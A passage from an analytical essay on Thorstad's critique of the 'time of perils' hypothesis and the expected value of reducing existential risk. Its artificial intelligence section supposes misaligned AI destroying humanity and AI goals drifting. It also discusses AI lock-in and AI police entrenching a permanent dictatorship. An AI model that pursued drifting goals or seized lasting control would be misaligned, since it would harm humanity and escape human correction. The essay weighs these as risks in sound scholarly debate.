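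Thorstad accepts that distance could protect such settlements, but thinks they will take many millennia to build. That may be an overestimate. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over four centuries. No spacecraft has come close to that speed, and a new colony would need more time to become self-sufficient, but the laws of physics do not require a wait of millennia. The length of the delay matters greatly to a pessimist about risk, because at a risk of 20% per century, humanity is almost thirty times as likely to survive five centuries as twenty.

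### Artificial intelligence

*High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves out the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. It says in a footnote that the questions involved are too difficult for one paper. The omission is important because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of existential risk, and an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity might be powerful enough to protect it if its goals were aligned with ours.

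The risk from AI may also differ in kind from the risk in Thorstad's models. Some risks, like that of nuclear war, recur for as long as we live with them, while others come from a transition and end when it is over. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies this distinction, which comes from Bostrom, to AI. The first kind of risk builds up with each month that people use a dangerous model, and the second with each advance to a stronger one. In the paper's main scenario, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over eighteen months, a figure from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. That figure clearly describes a single transition, since no one could expect a 75% risk every eighteen months for thousands of years.

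Treating a transition as a recurring risk can be badly misleading. Suppose superhuman AI will arrive only once, with a 20% chance of arriving in each century until it does and a 50% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives. Until then, the risk is 10% per century. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the arrival, after which this danger is gone. The Simple Model would instead treat the 10% risk as permanent, which implies that humanity has nine more centuries on average and that eventual extinction is certain. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader critique of Thorstad, Rendall adds that some suspected dangers may not exist at all. If superintelligent AI is impossible, waiting longer won't make it possible.

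But surviving one transition doesn't make humanity safe from other dangers. Nuclear weapons, for example, have remained a danger ever since their invention. If Ord's one-in-thirty estimate of the risk from pandemics applied to every later century, the future after a successful transition to AI would be worth only 29v. There may also be many dangerous transitions as new technologies keep arriving. To end the time of perils, the AI that humanity ends up with has to protect it from the remaining dangers, including those that AI helps to create.

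Shulman explained how this might happen in a comment on a forum post, *The discount rate is not zero*. He thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and lists several mechanisms:

- Wealth and technology could protect humanity from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation could stop biological attacks.
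- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter.
- Local production could let supply chains recover from disruption.
- Space settlements could survive disasters elsewhere.
- Aligned AI could block misaligned AI, along with many other threats.
- AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The last mechanism matters most for the claim that safety would be permanent. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, and then to stay there. Suppose each century brings a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety, and otherwise changes nothing. Humanity then has a one in three chance of reaching safety before it goes extinct, even though the risk stays high until it does.

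No human institution has lasted for anything like a billion years, but AI might avoid some of the reasons institutions decay. One reason is that rulers die, and their successors often want something else. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, argues that a digital system could copy its goals exactly and correct errors by comparing the copies, so an institution run by such systems could keep the same aims for millions of years or longer.

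Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Bernard, breaks the AI version of the time of perils argument into eighteen premises. Five concern whether aligned AI would keep the risk low. It must be able to deal with the other existential risks, stop any misaligned AI that appears later and remain aligned indefinitely. The argument also requires that no malicious person or group ever gains control of the aligned AI and that no unforeseen danger destroys humanity first.

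Bernard finds reasons to doubt each of these. Even a very capable AI may be unable to prevent a supervolcanic eruption or a war between great powers. Keeping AI aligned may require developers to limit what it can do, which would also limit its power to protect us. If biological attack remains easier than defence, safety may require more surveillance than people will accept. An AI's goals could also drift. If there is always more technology to discover, there may always be new ways to cause extinction.

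Rethink Priorities calculates that if all eighteen premises were necessary, independent and each 50% likely, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of being right. The report rightly warns against taking this figure seriously. Many of the premises are correlated, since an AI able to handle every other existential risk would probably also be able to stop a misaligned AI. Several, such as the premise that animals' lives in the future will not be too bad, have nothing to do with whether the danger will end. Bernard still thinks it reasonable to give the full argument a low probability.

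Stability could also be a disaster. AI police might enforce a dictatorship's rules as reliably as they would enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. A permanent dictatorship would count as safe in Thorstad's models, which cover only extinction, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of humanity's potential. Some of Shulman's mechanisms are therefore better reasons to expect humanity to last than to expect its future to be good.

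In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes part of the AI argument, the idea that AI will improve itself until it quickly becomes vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a few slow steps can hold up the whole process, and that computing power faces physical limits and brings diminishing returns. So far AI progress shows no sign of the slowdown this might suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. This weakens Thorstad's case for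 expecting slow progress, although task length does not measure general intelligence, and returns could still diminish later.

Shulman's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion within a few years, because the mechanisms he describes could develop over a few centuries. If Thorstad is right about the singularity, AI may still end the time of perils, but humanity would have to survive longer first.

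## Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

Nobody has shown that the danger will end soon, but the case for reducing existential risk may not require proof of this. Even a small credence, or degree of belief, in a short time of perils followed by lasting safety could give risk reduction a high expected value, even if we strongly suspect that the danger will never end.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries, and the future after that is worth 100 million v. It could be worth that much if the later risk is only one in 100 million per century, or if the later risk is 1% but each safe century is worth a million times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.6 million v, according to the time of perils formula. If the risk instead stays at 20% forever, the same cut is worth 0.1 v. The table shows how much the possibility that the risk falls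 adds to the expected value of the cut.

| Credence in the hopeful possibility | Amount it adds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 160,000v |
| 1% | 16,000v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16v |
| 1 in a million | 1.6v |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0016v |

Someone who is 99% sure that the danger will never end should still value the cut at about 16,000v. The possibility that the danger ends adds more to the expected value than the possibility that it never does, unless the probability of its ending is below about one in 16 million.

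In the online discussion of his working paper in 2022, Thorstad conceded that a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give reducing risk astronomical value. In the table, a chance that small adds only 1.6v, so he must have been assuming a safe future worth far more than 100 million v.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell generalized the point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). If one credible model of the future implies enormous stakes, the stakes are enormous in expectation, even if the other models deserve 99% of our credence. Chappell later used the term "best model fallacy" for the mistake of calculating as if the most likely model were certainly true. He thinks Thorstad's working paper makes this mistake, because its abstract goes from the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" to a conclusion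 about the value of reducing risk. The hypothesis would have to be extremely improbable to support that conclusion.

Chappell's rule has an exception for possibilities in which preventing extinction would do harm. Someone might give 1% credence to a safe and happy future and 1% to an equally long dictatorship that makes everyone miserable. Preventing extinction would make both more likely, so the expected gain and loss could cancel. When a reader questioned the rule, Chappell agreed that other possibilities could in principle outweigh a 1% chance of something extremely good. But he thinks that in practice many efforts have a chance of vast benefits with no comparable risk of vast harm.

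The hopeful possibility also has to be one in which risk stays low. Thorstad pointed out in 2022 that risk might fall by four orders of magnitude but occasionally rise again. If one century in every hundred after the perilous period carried a 20% risk, and the other 99 carried none, the future after that period would be worth about 500v. The 10% cut would then be worth 8v, and a 1% credence in this future would add only 0.08v.

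### Not knowing how high the risk is

Shulman's comment on *The discount rate is not zero* lists ways that civilisation could become safe. It also uses a result from the economist Martin Weitzman. If we are unsure which discount rate is correct, the average rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible one, because benefits discounted at higher rates soon become negligible. A permanent extinction risk works like a discount rate, so the same reasoning applies.

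Someone might think the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% for ever or 0.1% for ever. The average is about 10%, and a constant 10% risk would give humanity roughly a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty centuries. But this person should put the chance at about 48%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is low. Uncertainty about the risk roughly halves the expected future compared with certain safety, whereas a constant 10% risk would destroy almost all of it. Shulman therefore thinks that a better-than-even chance of reaching a stable state gives civilisation a life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as certainty of reaching one would.

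Another commenter on the same post argued that survival is evidence of low risk. If a basketball team expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than people thought, not just lucky. Similarly, a civilisation that survives for many centuries was probably never in much danger. If the person in the example sees humanity survive ten more centuries, their credence in the 20% risk should drop from 50% to about 10%, and their estimate of the risk in the next century from 10% to 2%.

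Both arguments are sound as arguments about how long humanity will last, but they don't by themselves show that reducing risk is more valuable. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% for ever or 0.1% for ever, so being unsure which it is doesn't change the value of the cut.

It is easy to overvalue the cut by averaging across possible worlds first. In the example, the expected future is worth about 500v and the average risk is about 10%. Putting those averages into Holmes's shortcut gives 5.6v for the cut, 56 times too much. This combines the reduction in risk from permanently vulnerable worlds with the value of the future from permanently safe ones, which a commenter on Thorstad's 2022 paper called "borrowing". A cut is worth more than fv only in worlds where the risk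 is higher now than it will be later, so any extra value depends on our credence in a change from danger to safety.

In a comment on Chappell's post, a reader who posts as tobycrisford objected that anyone with a 10% credence in a time of perils must also think extinction in some distant century almost impossible, which seemed just as overconfident as dismissing the hypothesis. The reader later withdrew the objection because the risk doesn't need to fall so fast. It can fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, and if humanity had survived a million centuries, it would hardly be overconfident to put the risk in the next one at about one in a million.

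Suppose existential risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the third and so on, always 20% divided by the number of the century. Humanity then has a 3.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If every century is worth v, the expected value of the future up to that point is about 427,000v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 10,700v. But someone who believes the risk is constant, and is unsure only of its level, could predict exactly the same series of risks, because each century survived would lower their estimate of that level. (This happens if their uncertainty follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8.) For that person, the cut is worth only 0.1v. Someone who thinks the world is really becoming safer should value the cut about 100,000 times as much, even though the two agree about humanity's chance of surviving to any given date.

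### How surprising is a danger that ends?

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk stays moderate for a long time, rises sharply, then falls to almost nothing and remains there forever. In the 2022 discussion, Thorstad argued that few quantities in nature behave like this. Without a specific argument for expecting such a fall, he would put the hypothesis's probability below one in a million and perhaps below one in a billion.

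A reader replied that every other path the risk could take is surprising too. Pessimists already accept that the risk is high now, and humanity's long survival shows that it used to be far lower. So the risk has jumped, and it will either stay high or fall again. The reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high, and noted that people rarely face an extreme risk of death, such as one in four, in period after period. An infection or a gunshot may carry a high risk of death, but the risk usually falls for those who survive.

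Another commenter replied that lasting danger is likely on many of the paths risk could take. If risk follows a steady trend, it will keep rising. If it changes suddenly but rarely, the present level will probably persist. If it oscillates or wanders at random, it will be high again many times, and humanity has to survive every time. A fall to very low risk within a few centuries is also only one of many ways risk could fall. The first reader conceded that leaving out oscillation had been a serious mistake, and thought general considerations like these might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false.

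Someone who is 99.9% confident that lasting safety won't be achieved still gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance, which adds 1,600v in the first example. General claims about how quantities behave seem far too weak to justify odds of a billion to one against lasting safety, especially when the level of risk depends on people who are trying to lower it.

But patients who recover return to their ordinary risk of death, not to one thousands of times lower, so the comparison with illness does little to show that humanity's risk would fall that far. If humanity returned only to the natural level of risk, the 10% cut would be worth 160v, and a 1% credence would add 1.6v. To reach the 100 million v in the example, the future would have to be far safer than any period in our history, or its centuries far more valuable than ours. Precedent gives little support to either, so people who expect them have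 to argue from specific causes, such as the mechanisms on Shulman's list or the settlement of space.

### The exchange of December 2025

The dispute sharpened over another paper, Thorstad (2023), *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which examined published estimates of how much good it does to reduce the risk. Nick Bostrom had imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replied that this calculation assumes people today can reduce the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, existential risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

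The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. On the highest of their three estimates of that risk, the programme would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century and assumed that the programme would work only in this century, which raised the cost to between $250 and $1,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost was between $13 and $50. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the programme is more cost-effective than they are at the optimist's 1% but not at the pessimist's 20%.

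(The third mistake is to assume that future populations will grow as large as resources allow, although birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer.)

The paper mostly sets the time of perils hypothesis aside, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog criticized it for this in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that, having avoided one catastrophe, it would survive the others until then. These doubts make preventing the catastrophe only 100 times less valuable. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. Even if that figure has just a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10^48, which is so large that dividing it by 100 hardly matters.

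*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that 10^52 is much too low, since there is some chance of far larger or even infinite populations. Including infinite populations weakens the argument. If any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then, as a commenter on the post noticed, every other action has infinite expected value too, because each leaves some chance of the same outcome. Expected value would then give no reason to prefer preventing extinction to anything else.

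Thorstad answered both writers in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published on the blog Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025. He called their reply the "nontrivial probability gambit", meaning that they assign a claim a probability large enough to matter without offering new evidence for it. He compared it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. An old objection to the wager is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad added his own example, a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it a probability below one in 10^100. He argued that since countless incompatible stories about the far future are possible, most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who wants to give one of them 1% has to argue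 for it.

The philosopher David Mathers commented on the post that the comparison is poor. He argued that risk could fall in many ways, whereas the time of carols is one very specific story. People also want to survive and will probably continue to, so they have a lasting motive to make the world safe, while nobody has a similar motive to bring about endless carols. Mathers suspected that Thorstad was wrong to treat the time of perils as extremely improbable, but he thought the matter was very hard to assess.

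Reflective Altruism also describes the strategy of Thorstad's book manuscript *Beyond longtermism*, which he calls "shedding zeroes". Each objection is meant to remove a few orders of magnitude from the value of longtermism's favoured projects, until ordinary charities can compete. He does not expect any single objection to defeat longtermism. Doubt about the time of perils might remove five zeroes, doubt about the size of future populations a few more, and moral uncertainty others. Supporters can answer one objection by saying that a small probability is enough, but each time they give up some of the value they began with.

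Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough depends on how valuable the future could be. In the first example, the cut in risk is worth 16 million times more with a time of perils than with permanent danger, and small probabilities could quickly cancel those seven zeroes. Someone who starts from 10^52 future people would have dozens of zeroes to cancel, and someone who allows for ever larger populations can always add more. Thorstad's strategy therefore works best against people who think the future's value has some limit.

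Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. His post used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and did not try to prove that the time of perils hypothesis deserves that probability. He objected that the published article calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which doesn't rule out high stakes. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probability should count as the default. He finds Shulman's case for eventual stability reasonably plausible, and thinks each side must offer arguments to persuade the other.

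Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities because his arguments don't establish one. His 2022 concession confirms that he understood the point about expected value. Chappell is still right that "inconclusive" is too weak to support the conclusion, and a reader of the article could easily think that doubt about the hypothesis was enough. To defeat the case for reducing risk on its own terms, Thorstad would have to show that the hopeful possibility is extremely improbable, and the article doesn't attempt this.

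The economist Philip Trammell had given a harsher verdict in an online discussion in May 2025. As far as he could see, every important argument in Thorstad's papers on these subjects had been "refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". His worked example was about a different paper, on how often the best action is the one that most benefits the far future. He said he had emailed Thorstad an objection to the paper on the time of perils, but not what it was. His comments therefore give readers no specific objection to weigh against the argument about pessimism.

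### Relying on tiny probabilities

All of this assumes that we should maximise expected value even when the probabilities are minute. The philosopher Christian Tarsney tested how much the case for longtermism depends on that assumption, using models in which the more distant future is harder to affect predictably. He found the case robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views about the world, the case depends heavily on those chances. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a prize, however small, can be worth giving up a certain good for if the prize is large enough.

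In the first example, the 10% cut has a 1.6% chance of making the difference between extinction and a safe future if the hopeful possibility is true. With a credence of 1% in that possibility, the overall chance is about one in 6,000. Acting on a chance that size isn't fanatical by ordinary standards. As Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out, people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. With a credence of one in 100,000, the overall chance falls to about one in six million, and whether we should act on it depends on which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Reflective Altruism lists several proposed thresholds. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested about one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton suggests five in 10^16.

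The choice of threshold matters even more for individuals. If the hopeful possibility has a 1% chance of being true, a donor whose gift removes a billionth of this century's risk has about a one in 600 billion chance of making the difference. This is far below Borel's threshold, though still above Monton's. Greaves and MacAskill avoid the difficulty by considering what society as a whole can do, since many such gifts together could have a substantial chance of success. Thorstad replies that also accounting for doubts about which moral theory and which decision theory are right could push the probability of the best outcomes below even Monton's threshold.

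Refusing to rely on tiny probabilities also has a drawback, since it sometimes means turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. The only way to avoid both this and fanaticism is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.
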